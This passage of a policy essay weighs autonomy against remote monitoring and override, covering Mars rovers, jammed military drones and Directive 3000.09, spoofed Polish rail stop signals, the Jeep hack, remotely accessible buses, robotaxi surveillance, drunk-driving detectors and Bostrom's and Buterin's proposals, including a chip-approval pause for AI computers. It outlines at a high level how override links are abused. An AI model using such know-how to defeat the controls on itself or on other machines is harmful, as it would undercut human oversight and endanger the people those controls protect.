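| DJI geofence | Drone enters a restricted area; refuse to fly | Satellite position and a stored map | The drone until 2025, now the operator |

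The successful mechanisms address a narrow danger and have a clear rule for when to act. A computer can calculate whether an F-16 will hit a hillside. Determining whether a drone flight is legitimate is harder, because legitimacy depends on permissions and exceptions that the computer's sensors cannot detect.

But MCAS also had a narrow purpose and a clear rule, so these two conditions are not enough. It acted on one sensor's reading without checking it against another. Rocket units combine readings from several sensors, and Boeing's remedy was to make MCAS compare the two sensors the aircraft already had.

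Whether the machine or the person has priority also has to be settled before they conflict. The machine doesn't always have to come first, since pilots can overrule Auto GCAS and the repaired MCAS. At Überlingen, a fixed rule favouring either the collision-avoidance system or the controller would have been safer than leaving each crew to choose. A person who has priority over a mechanism must know about it and have a practical way to stop it.

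The Starship case shows that the protective action must also work once triggered, a condition unrelated to authority. Five well-known cases cannot prove that a mechanism meeting all these conditions will be safe, but they help explain which robotaxi decisions are suitable for local protection.

Emergency braking is well suited to on-board protection because the danger is physical, the response is usually clear and the car can compare several sensors. Staying behind a school bus also has a clear rule. If the on-board system took priority, as TCAS does over air traffic control, a car that detected an extended stop arm would keep waiting whatever a remote agent answered. This would guard against mistakes like the one in Austin.

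Keeping out of roadworks is closer to the DJI case, because the car depends on somebody else to keep its map of closures up to date.

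## What if no link to a centre can be relied on?

A robotaxi that loses its connection can usually stop and wait to reconnect. But a rover on Mars can't have a live connection, and an enemy may jam a military drone's radio link. Engineers make machines like these autonomous because a centre cannot reach them in time, or at all. The claim that autonomy requires central monitoring and override assumes the opposite order, in which autonomy comes first and creates the need for a centre.

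### A rover that nobody can steer live

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to get there. If a picture from NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, showed a hazard, a command based on that picture would reach the rover 6 to 44 minutes after the picture was sent. The rover has a top speed of about 4.2 centimetres per second and could cover 15 to 110 metres in that time. In practice the delay is longer, because the team usually sends the rover one plan for the whole day.

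The team chooses the destination and marks areas to avoid. As the rover drives, its software maps obstacles from photographs of the ground and picks a path around them, and the rover stops if the software cannot find a safe one. The mission's engineers reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that this software had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was almost 700 metres. Other software on board chooses rocks for an instrument to examine, without waiting for the scientists.

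If a Mars rover detects a fault it cannot fix, it enters safe mode. It stops driving and research, keeps itself powered and warm, and listens for instructions. This is a minimal risk condition that can last for days. Roughly every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and could corrupt radio commands, so NASA sends none for about two weeks. During that time, the rovers stay parked and follow a simple plan loaded beforehand.

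Safe mode helps only with faults that the rover detects, and people on Earth find others when they review its data. In February 2013 engineers noticed that Curiosity, an older rover, was sending its current status but no recorded data, and had not entered sleep mode on schedule. They traced this to a memory fault and switched the rover to its spare computer. Later that year, photographs showed that its wheels were wearing out faster than expected. The team chose smoother routes and in 2017 sent software that reduced the load on the wheels.

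Curiosity has worked on Mars since 2012, and nobody has ever been able to overrule it in real time. It is the best counterexample so far to the claim that greater autonomy presupposes stronger central monitoring and override. It is a limited one, though, because the rover moves slowly, there is nobody on Mars for it to hurt, and its team can usually correct it the next day.

### When jamming cuts the link

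Military drones usually rely on a link to a pilot, who flies the drone, finds a target and decides whether to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this "tether" as the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Electronic warfare, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, so both armies have a strong reason to put more of the guidance on board.

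They also want to save labour. CSIS estimates that a strike with a single small drone takes three to six people. On-board help with navigation and target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. It is unclear how far autonomy has gone beyond that, because CSIS states that nobody has fielded complete on-board autonomy but later, in the same analysis, that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

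The timing of a link failure matters a great deal for policy. Suppose an operator has picked out a particular vehicle and jamming begins in the last seconds of the drone's flight. Software that completes the attack is carrying out a human choice, though the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian comes near. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone has to abort or select one itself.

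The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) distinguishes these two cases. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

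In Ukraine, moving guidance on board drones has not made the centre less important. The country uses around 400 types of drone, and its Delta software combines their data with satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. According to CSIS, the force would be ungovernable without a shared software layer of this kind. That fits the altered growth version, in which the need for central monitoring grows with the number of machines. Delta also shows that a centre can be software rather than a person. Its successors may select targets themselves, and CSIS wants the US definition of an autonomous weapon to cover command software as well as the drone that strikes.

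### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive allows autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level may differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment here means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually.

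Weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the attack.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people, if an operator supervises them and can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A lethal weapon that chooses its targets while out of radio contact would not qualify, so it would need both approvals unless the deputy secretary of defense waived them for urgent military need. The directive therefore requires more scrutiny in advance when nobody can intervene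 later.

The directive's text may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

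The memorandum calls for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. It also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable such a system, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. On this view, the power to override the system belongs to the military chain of command, and a manufacturer that has that power is a threat.

Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the update will weaken the directive. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he says the current rules limit where such weapons may operate and make it possible to stop them. He warns that fewer safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians.

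Congress may also write rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

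The draft does not settle whether supervision requires a link that works throughout the attack, even under jamming. Requiring one would exclude the weapons that militaries want for jammed battlefields, but if a link that works in good conditions is enough, supervision could disappear when the fighting starts.

### Control over each strike, or limits set beforehand

Other governments use different words. In a joint statement in September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgment and care, and to clear human responsibility. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" but describes its position as meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Governments that support meaningful human control can therefore still disagree about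 when a person has to exercise it.

On the strict view, a person must judge each use of force with current information. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both judgments can change within minutes, since soldiers may surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside a tank that was a lawful target when the drone took off. If software chose the target, it may also be unclear who should be held responsible for a wrongful death.

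Their opponents reply that a commander exercises judgment by setting limits before launch, such as restricting the weapon to military vehicles, to a few square kilometres that civilians have left, and to the next half hour. The 2018 US government paper supports this approach by treating human judgment as flexible, and another from the same year argues that automated targeting can be more accurate and cause fewer civilian casualties. The research on remote supervision also supports them, since an operator with a few seconds and a broken video picture may not judge well.

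How well such limits replace a live decision depends on how tight they are. Suppose that a civilian lorry which the software could mistake for a military one enters the area once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives while the weapon is active is

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

where t is the number of hours. For half an hour, P is about 5%. For a full day it is 91%. If traffic is spread evenly, doubling the area roughly doubles the rate of arrivals. A half-hour permit for a small area and a day-long permit for a whole district are therefore very different, though in both cases a person set the limits in advance.

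The estimate is only as accurate as the commander's traffic figure. If shelling closes the main road and sends families down a quiet one, that figure will be wrong, and a weapon out of contact cannot receive the correction. This seems to me the strongest reason to insist on very short time limits where no one can make a live decision.

A separate objection is that the technology is not good enough yet. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's frontier AI is too unreliable for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that he also accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. Better models could answer his objection, but not the objection of people who think a machine should never decide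 to kill.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

Many governments had wanted that mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Binding rules need not amount to a ban, which only about 30 countries had called for, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support one.

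The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last two days. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three both had been removed.

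States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its content and legal status still open. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks that either the United States or Russia can veto this process, and that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from those two countries. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did leave the forum, and concluded their own treaty in 1997, but the major military powers stayed out of it and could also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

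### What is left of central control

Without live override, a centre can still authorise a machine beforehand, build limits into it and examine its records afterwards. Rocket ranges already work much the same way once a rocket with an on-board safety unit has launched.

| Stage | Mars rover | Weapon out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The team chooses a destination and checks the plan | Officials approve the weapon, and a commander sets the target, area and time |
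| During | The rover avoids hazards and stops if it finds no safe path | The weapon breaks off if it cannot stay within its limits |
| After | The team studies pictures and logs, then corrects the next plan | Investigators examine whatever records survive |

The last stage is much weaker for many weapons. A rover sends its records home and can then receive new instructions. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its log, and jamming may have stopped it from transmitting the log first. Investigators may have only its launch settings and the damage on the ground. Even complete records could only prevent later mistakes, because the strike has already happened.

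People accept this arrangement for a rover largely because of who bears the risk. If Perseverance drives into soft sand, NASA loses an expensive machine it chose to risk. The people near a target never agreed to the weapon's limits, and a wrong strike cannot be undone. An enemy will also use decoys and false signals to trick the weapon's software into mistakes, a problem the rover doesn't face on Mars. Opposition is weaker when the targets are incoming missiles and there is no time for a human decision, which is close to the defensive exemption in Directive 3000.09.

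Stopping also has different consequences for the two machines. A rover team can tell its machine to halt whenever it is in doubt and will usually lose only a day of research, but an army that sets the same rule may lose the battle. The directive allows for this in its definition of failure, which says that minimising failures does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible by never attacking.

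## What risks do remote override and constant monitoring create?

A weapon out of contact is dangerous partly because nobody can call it back. Buses, tractors and robotaxis that stay in contact carry a different risk, because an intruder, a detective looking for video or a manufacturer in a dispute with the owner may use the link. A company that can stop a thousand defective cars with one message has also made it possible to stop that many working cars at once.

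### False commands from outsiders

Poland's railways have an emergency radio signal, known as radio-stop, that halts nearby trains. In August 2023 unauthorized people sent false signals that stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over one weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). On 29 August false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions. Delays that day averaged seven minutes, and the network operator said passengers were in no danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and Poland's Internal Security Agency joined the investigation, as Notes from Poland (2023) reported.

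The radio-stop signals did less damage than an ordinary equipment failure in March 2022. That failure delayed 1,328 Polish trains, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. One reason is that radio-stop can only stop a train, and railway signals keep the next train at a distance, a protection that a car stopped on a motorway does not have.

A flaw in software shared by many cars exposes all of them at once, whereas a saboteur cutting brake lines has to reach each car. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over some functions of a Jeep Cherokee, in a demonstration arranged with the *Wired* journalist driving it. The car lost power on a busy motorway near St. Louis, with a lorry coming up behind. Three days after *Wired* published the article, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It sent owners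 a software update on a USB stick, and the cars' mobile network blocked the route the researchers had used. The company knew of no injuries.

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals, to find out what their makers could do remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

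According to Fortune (2025), concern about surveillance was one reason for the study, but the cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, which protects it from remote commands but also means that someone has to go to the bus to fix its software.

Yutong has sold tens of thousands of vehicles outside China, so other governments took notice. Norway's transport ministry discussed national measures with Ruter, and within days British and Danish authorities were checking buses in their own countries. RSIS (2026), a Singapore policy institute, urged its government to prepare for similar risks. The United States had already issued a rule in January 2025 that bans Chinese and Russian connectivity and automated-driving software from new passenger vehicles, starting with the 2027 model year. A ban based on nationality excludes the manufacturers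 that a rival government could most easily pressure, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who breaks into the systems of a domestic manufacturer with the same access.

Ruter's experts compare the electronics of today's buses with those of a 2016 car. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus. The experts expect isolation to become harder as manufacturers add driver support and autonomy. If they are right, a remote override becomes more dangerous as autonomy grows, which counts against the claim that greater autonomy requires stronger override, even if the need for an override also grows.

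### Limiting the damage from a stolen command

Authentication makes a machine check who sent a command before obeying it. Poland's rail operator already planned to move to a radio network with authentication and encryption, according to Cyber Daily. In the senator's file that opens with Interiano's letter for Aurora, May Mobility describes a system in which the car and the computer contacting it must each prove their identity with a digital certificate. The company also blocks expired instructions so that an old command cannot take effect later.

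Authentication does not protect against somebody who has a valid login. In 2010 a former employee of a Texas car dealer disabled more than 100 cars through the system the dealer used to immobilise them when customers missed payments. A secure network can also be a single point of failure. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* includes a warning that the newer type of rail radio is a tempting target, since damage to fibre-optic cables brought down the German network in 2022. An emergency signal also has to work for whoever sees the danger, because a security check could cause a crash if a railway worker's credentials fail while a lorry is stuck on the line.

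Designers can also limit what any command can do, whoever sends it. Aurora says in its letter that its trucks do not accept remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder can drive one remotely. Allowing only a stop command gives a weaker form of the same protection. On a road, that command should make the vehicle choose a safe place and stop there.

Software enforces these limits, and an update can rewrite that software, so updates need more protection than ordinary commands. Ruter is building firewalls that keep control local, and it is adding a delay to the connection so that its staff can inspect each update before it reaches a bus. A delay lets the operator block a manufacturer's update, but it also holds back urgent repairs.

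A company can require several people to approve commands to a whole fleet. Suppose three managers hold separate keys, an intruder has a 1% chance of getting each key, each manager is available 95% of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an intruder can give the order | Chance that staff can give it when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 99.99% |
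| Any two of three | 0.03% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 85.7% |

Requiring approval from two of the three managers makes a false order about 100 times less likely and only slightly increases the chance that a real one can't be approved. Requiring all three would leave the company unable to stop its fleet about one time in seven. The real benefit of requiring two may be smaller, because one fraudulent email could fool two managers, and one power cut could make all three unreachable.

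A company could also send the stop command in stages. If it stops 4,000 cars at 100 a minute, and staff detect a false order after five minutes, they can keep the other 3,500 running. A genuine order would take 40 minutes to reach the whole fleet, which is too slow for a defect that is killing people but acceptable for many other defects.

The last defence is a machine that stays safe when its remote link fails, for example by pulling over. But if every vehicle in a fleet stops as soon as it loses contact, an attacker can stop them all by blocking the link, without forging a command. A vehicle that can finish an ordinary trip offline is harder to disrupt, but a recall order may reach it late.

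### Police and robotaxi video

Robotaxis need cameras to drive, and police have obtained warrants for the recordings. In December 2021, San Francisco detectives investigating the murder of Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver, noticed Waymo cars in local surveillance footage. They obtained a warrant for hours of the cars' video. By July 2023, courts in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, had issued at least nine warrants for Waymo footage and one for Cruise footage, according to a Bloomberg investigation reported in The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023). The cases included burglaries, hit-and-runs and an attempted kidnapping.

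The results were mixed. In the Yusufi case, Waymo's cars had not filmed the vehicle detectives were looking for, and prosecutors did not use the video. In Mesa, Arizona, a teenager said a man had tried to force her into his car as she waited to get into a Waymo. The footage contradicted her account, and the detective closed the case. Video can therefore protect people who are wrongly accused, as well as help secure convictions.

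The objection is mainly that the cameras record people who are not suspected of anything. Unlike a shop camera, which films one doorway, a robotaxi fleet films thousands of streets, and one company holds the recordings. Waymo blurs faces and number plates in the footage it hands over, but two of the San Francisco warrants included a request for a "true and accurate depiction", apparently to get the unblurred version. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that Los Angeles police later published Waymo footage on YouTube to find a hit-and-run driver. The same force obtained video from a pavement delivery robot, according to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*.

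Waymo says it will reject requests for footage that come without a warrant or other legal order (Gizmodo, *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*). This protects bystanders only as long as the company keeps the policy or the law requires it. A 2022 analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that few US states had specific laws on police access to data from autonomous vehicles, according to Criminal Legal News.

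Refusing police access to video can also harm people. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars around Phoenix go unsolved, and that police repeatedly requested video they never received. A rule could treat requests for video from a robotaxi involved in a crash differently from requests for video from cars that may have driven past an incident. Crash investigators need a minute or two of video from one car, which reveals far less than several hours from every car in the district.

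Cameras inside the car also put passengers' privacy at risk. In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, with two 15-year-olds inside and called the police. The teenagers had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from the car. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* reports that the company's systems had detected the behaviour, so Waymo used both monitoring and override against its passengers. Police, who had received a report of a firearm, carried out what they called a high-risk stop and then released the pair to their parents.

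Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compares monitoring passengers to a taxi driver looking in the rear-view mirror. The comparison fits the decision to intervene, since a driver who saw a gun would probably stop too. It fits the recordings less well, because a driver cannot replay every journey years later or search thousands of cars for one face. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT disputes that passengers have to be monitored and notes that technology exists to protect their privacy.

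Remote assistance increases the number of people who could watch passengers. A letter from the Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) asked the US transportation secretary for an investigation into whether staff abroad could access sound or video from inside the cars. A company can reduce this risk without relocating its agents by showing them only the outside cameras unless a passenger asks for help.

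### Location data for insurers and governments

Location and driving data can reveal a great deal about a driver, even without cameras in the car. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, accused General Motors and its OnStar service of collecting precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles and selling it without proper consent. According to the complaint, GM sometimes recorded a car's location every three seconds. Insurers could use such data to set prices, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* says some drivers saw their premiums rise.

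The FTC's final order, issued in January 2026, bans GM for five years from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals. For 20 years, GM must also get a driver's express consent before it collects or shares data from a connected vehicle, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it. The order binds only GM, so another manufacturer could do what GM did until a regulator or court intervened.

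A 2018 Associated Press investigation found that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and GM, were sending the positions of electric vehicles and dozens of other measurements directly to government-backed monitoring centres in China. The national technical standard, which also covers plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell vehicles, requires reports of speed, mileage, battery condition, faults, latitude and longitude at least every 30 seconds.

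Many owners did not know that their cars were sending data. Officials told the Associated Press that the data served public safety, industrial planning and the prevention of subsidy fraud. Battery readings can reveal a dangerous defect across a whole car model. But the deputy director of the Shanghai centre said that the centre could share personal information if the government explicitly asked.

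Surveillance needs much less data than live override does. A car at 30 mph covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so location reports sent every 30 seconds are useless for preventing a crash, but they are enough to show where someone sleeps, works and worships.

### Live streams and on-board recorders

An on-board recorder can serve many of the same safety purposes as constant monitoring while exposing much less data. It keeps only the last few minutes of data in the vehicle, continually overwriting what is older. After a crash or another trigger, it saves the relevant part for investigators.

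If 4,000 robotaxis each drove 15 hours a day and streamed everything to a centre, it would receive 60,000 hours of recordings daily. If they sent only the two minutes around each of 100 daily incidents, it would receive about 3.3 hours, roughly 18,000 times less. A detective with a warrant for the centre's recordings of a whole street on an ordinary afternoon would then usually find none.

Recorders cannot replace every use of a live feed. A remote agent needs current pictures to help a stuck car, and a fire may destroy a car's recorder. A recorder also keeps data only when something triggers it, so if a car drives smoothly past closure signs without detecting anything wrong, the evidence may be overwritten. Waymo found the roadworks fault its cars shared by comparing this kind of event across several of them.

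Combining several limited kinds of data collection would lose less information. Cars could send brief technical reports, such as braking events and software faults, without images. They could open a video link when they request help and close it afterwards, and save a longer clip when somebody outside reports a problem soon enough. Engineers could also collect a small random sample of trips, with faces blurred, to look for faults that none of these triggers catch. This combination would miss some rare defects that continuous recording would reveal, so choosing between them is partly a judgement about how much privacy to give up to recall defective cars earlier.

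### Disabling somebody else's machine

In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and drove some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the thieves could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. Few people would object to locking stolen machinery, but the incident also showed farmers elsewhere that someone other than the owner could immobilise a tractor.

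Lenders have used remote override against their customers. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that about two million US vehicles had devices that let a lender prevent them from starting. A woman in Las Vegas who was behind on her payments could not start her car to take her feverish daughter to hospital. The device worked as intended and the lender had a claim on the car, but the person who sent the command did not know that she had a sick child to drive to hospital.

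A manufacturer can have power over a machine's owner without a live link to the machine. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes a Polish dispute over 30 trains made by Newag that would not run after a competitor had serviced them. The competitor hired hackers, who concluded that Newag might have programmed the trains to fail under certain conditions. One was a stay of more than ten days at locations that matched rival workshops. Newag denies sabotaging the trains. If the hackers are right, the onboard software gave Newag power over the owner as effectively as a remote command would have, and it was harder to detect because Newag did not have to send a command.

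Governments can also use safety powers against opponents. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, China, assigned red COVID-19 health codes on the phones of 1,317 bank customers, many of whom had planned to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. A red code barred people from public transport and could send them into quarantine. The authorities later punished five officials. Officials could similarly stop protesters by controlling which driverless cars may enter a district, and passengers would find it hard to tell a political restriction from a technical fault.

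Owners would be safer if a lender or manufacturer had to give notice before disabling a vehicle, if the command took effect only after the vehicle had parked, and if an emergency mode still allowed a trip to hospital. With access to a log, owners could at least see who sent the command. These rules would protect owners better from abuse by companies than by a government that also controls the courts.

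### The US dispute over impaired-driving technology

The "kill switch" that Americans have been arguing about since 2021 is technology that detects impaired drivers, not a remote override. Section 24220 of that year's infrastructure law told the road-safety regulator to require it in new passenger vehicles. The technology must work passively, meaning that the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. It could measure blood alcohol, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

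Representative Keith Self of Texas claimed that the law would let the government "shut off your car whenever it wants". Kelley Blue Book points out that the law would have the car disable itself, which is arguably a kill switch but not one the government controls. An advertisement in Michigan's race for governor claimed that "the government and AI" could take control of cars starting in 2027. Michigan Public's *Fact check* (2026) found no evidence that AI would be involved and no sign that the law was about to take effect.

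The technology would be a local safety mechanism that the state requires. The definition does not require a connection to the police, the manufacturer or anyone else, but it does not forbid one either, so the worry about data is more reasonable than the claim about government control. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wants the sensors to collect only what they need and to work entirely within the car, and a rule could require both.

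Supporters base their case on the number of deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. MADD, which campaigns against drunk driving, cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year.

Opponents of kill switch mandates have a strong argument about errors. *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars*, from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, raises the possibility that a malfunction could strand people in a dangerous place. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready* reviews breath, touch and camera sensors and finds that none can yet reliably distinguish impaired drivers from others without the driver's cooperation. NHTSA, the regulator,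 broadly agrees, reporting to Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that no product on the market detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively.

Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes, because most trips are sober. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. Suppose that a detector classifies 99.9% of sober drivers and 99.9% of impaired drivers correctly:

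- sober drivers stopped by mistake = 0.1% of about 226.9 billion, or 227 million
- impaired drivers stopped = 99.9% of 127 million, or about 127 million

About 64% of the drivers the detector stopped would be sober, and the average American driver would get roughly one false alarm a year. NHTSA gives a lower estimate of millions to tens of millions of errors, but doesn't show its calculation. The detector would have to correctly clear about 99.994% of sober drivers to keep them below 10% of those stopped.

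The danger also depends on what the car does after an alarm. NHTSA thinks preventing a parked car from moving would probably work well, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. Ignition interlocks, which require a breath test, already work well for people convicted of drunk driving. They cover far fewer drivers, but a court has first found a reason to restrict each driver.

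Congress has not settled the dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against blocking funding for the rule, according to AutoGuide's *Government Votes To Keep Funding The Drunk Driving Kill Switch Dream*. In June a House committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block that funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). NHTSA had not issued a regulation by late October, according to Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*. The law allows an extension until November 2027, and carmakers have nothing to comply with until the agency issues a final rule.

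### How much surveillance could danger justify?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the case for central monitoring much further than any transport regulator. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, such as a way for almost anyone to make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials.

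Bostrom argues that today's world would be unlikely to survive some black balls, because states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably stop states, and among billions of people a few would choose destruction. Suppose that eight billion people could use such a weapon and one in 100 million would try in a given year. That makes 80 attempts. If the police stopped 99% of them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

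1 − e^(−80 × 0.01) = 55%

Stopping 99.99% would reduce it to 0.8%. Ordinary policing cannot come close to this, so Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, software that flags suspicious activity, and officers who look at the feed and can send help or police. He does not claim that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he warns that such a system could support tyranny. He concludes only that if a black ball appears, very strong surveillance and global governance may be the only way to survive it.

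The strongest objection to Bostrom's monitoring system is that an authority able to stop almost every attacker could also stop almost every political opponent. Citizens can normally remove a bad government because they can organise without its knowledge, and the system would end that. If the wrong people gained control, they might never be removed. The system would also have to exist before anyone invented a technology that could destroy civilisation (Bostrom's "black ball"), so people would bear this risk for a danger that might never come. The case for such a system is weaker still for driverless cars and delivery drones, because they can kill people but cannot destroy a civilisation.

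In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes responding to dangerous technology differently, by speeding up technologies that make defence easier without giving anyone central control. He calls this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air against pandemics, more secure software and local energy supplies. Authentication makes a machine harder to misuse, and on-board collision avoidance makes it less likely to hurt someone. Both fit this approach because neither requires anyone to watch the machine.

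Buterin is open to some overrides. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed a way to pause the world's large AI computers if other measures failed. Their chips would need fresh approval from three international bodies each week to keep running, and a single approval would cover every chip. Nobody could shut down only an opponent's machines, which would prevent the kind of selective punishment that happened in Zhengzhou. The method would suit a vehicle fleet poorly, because a regulator usually wants to stop one defective model and keep other vehicles, such as ambulances, running.

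The best argument against decentralised defence is that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. People can filter the air in a building, but no household could protect itself from the nuclear weapon in Bostrom's example. Defence built into a machine also depends on its owner wanting it. Someone who plans to fly a drone into a crowd can remove its geofence and cut its link, leaving the crowd to rely on whatever defences are around it.

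## What do the rules require as autonomy grows?

Lawmakers have to make it possible to stop a faulty machine without giving too much power to whoever can stop it. No single law covers every kind of autonomous machine. Separate rules apply to factory vehicles, cars, drones and ships, and some govern the machine's design while others govern the company that runs it. These rules can be compared by asking whether someone must monitor the machine, whether someone outside it must be able to intervene, how much power that person has, who holds that power, and what the machine must do alone.

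### Supervised machinery in the EU

From 20 January 2027, a self-driving forklift or construction machine in the EU will need a working connection to a supervisor, at least in many cases. This requirement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which excludes most road vehicles, aircraft, ships and weapons.

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, who can give the machine limited orders. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active, which comes close to writing the presupposition version of the claim into law. But the regulation defines the surveillance as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch constantly. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that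 need a response, but it can only do this for dangers it detects.

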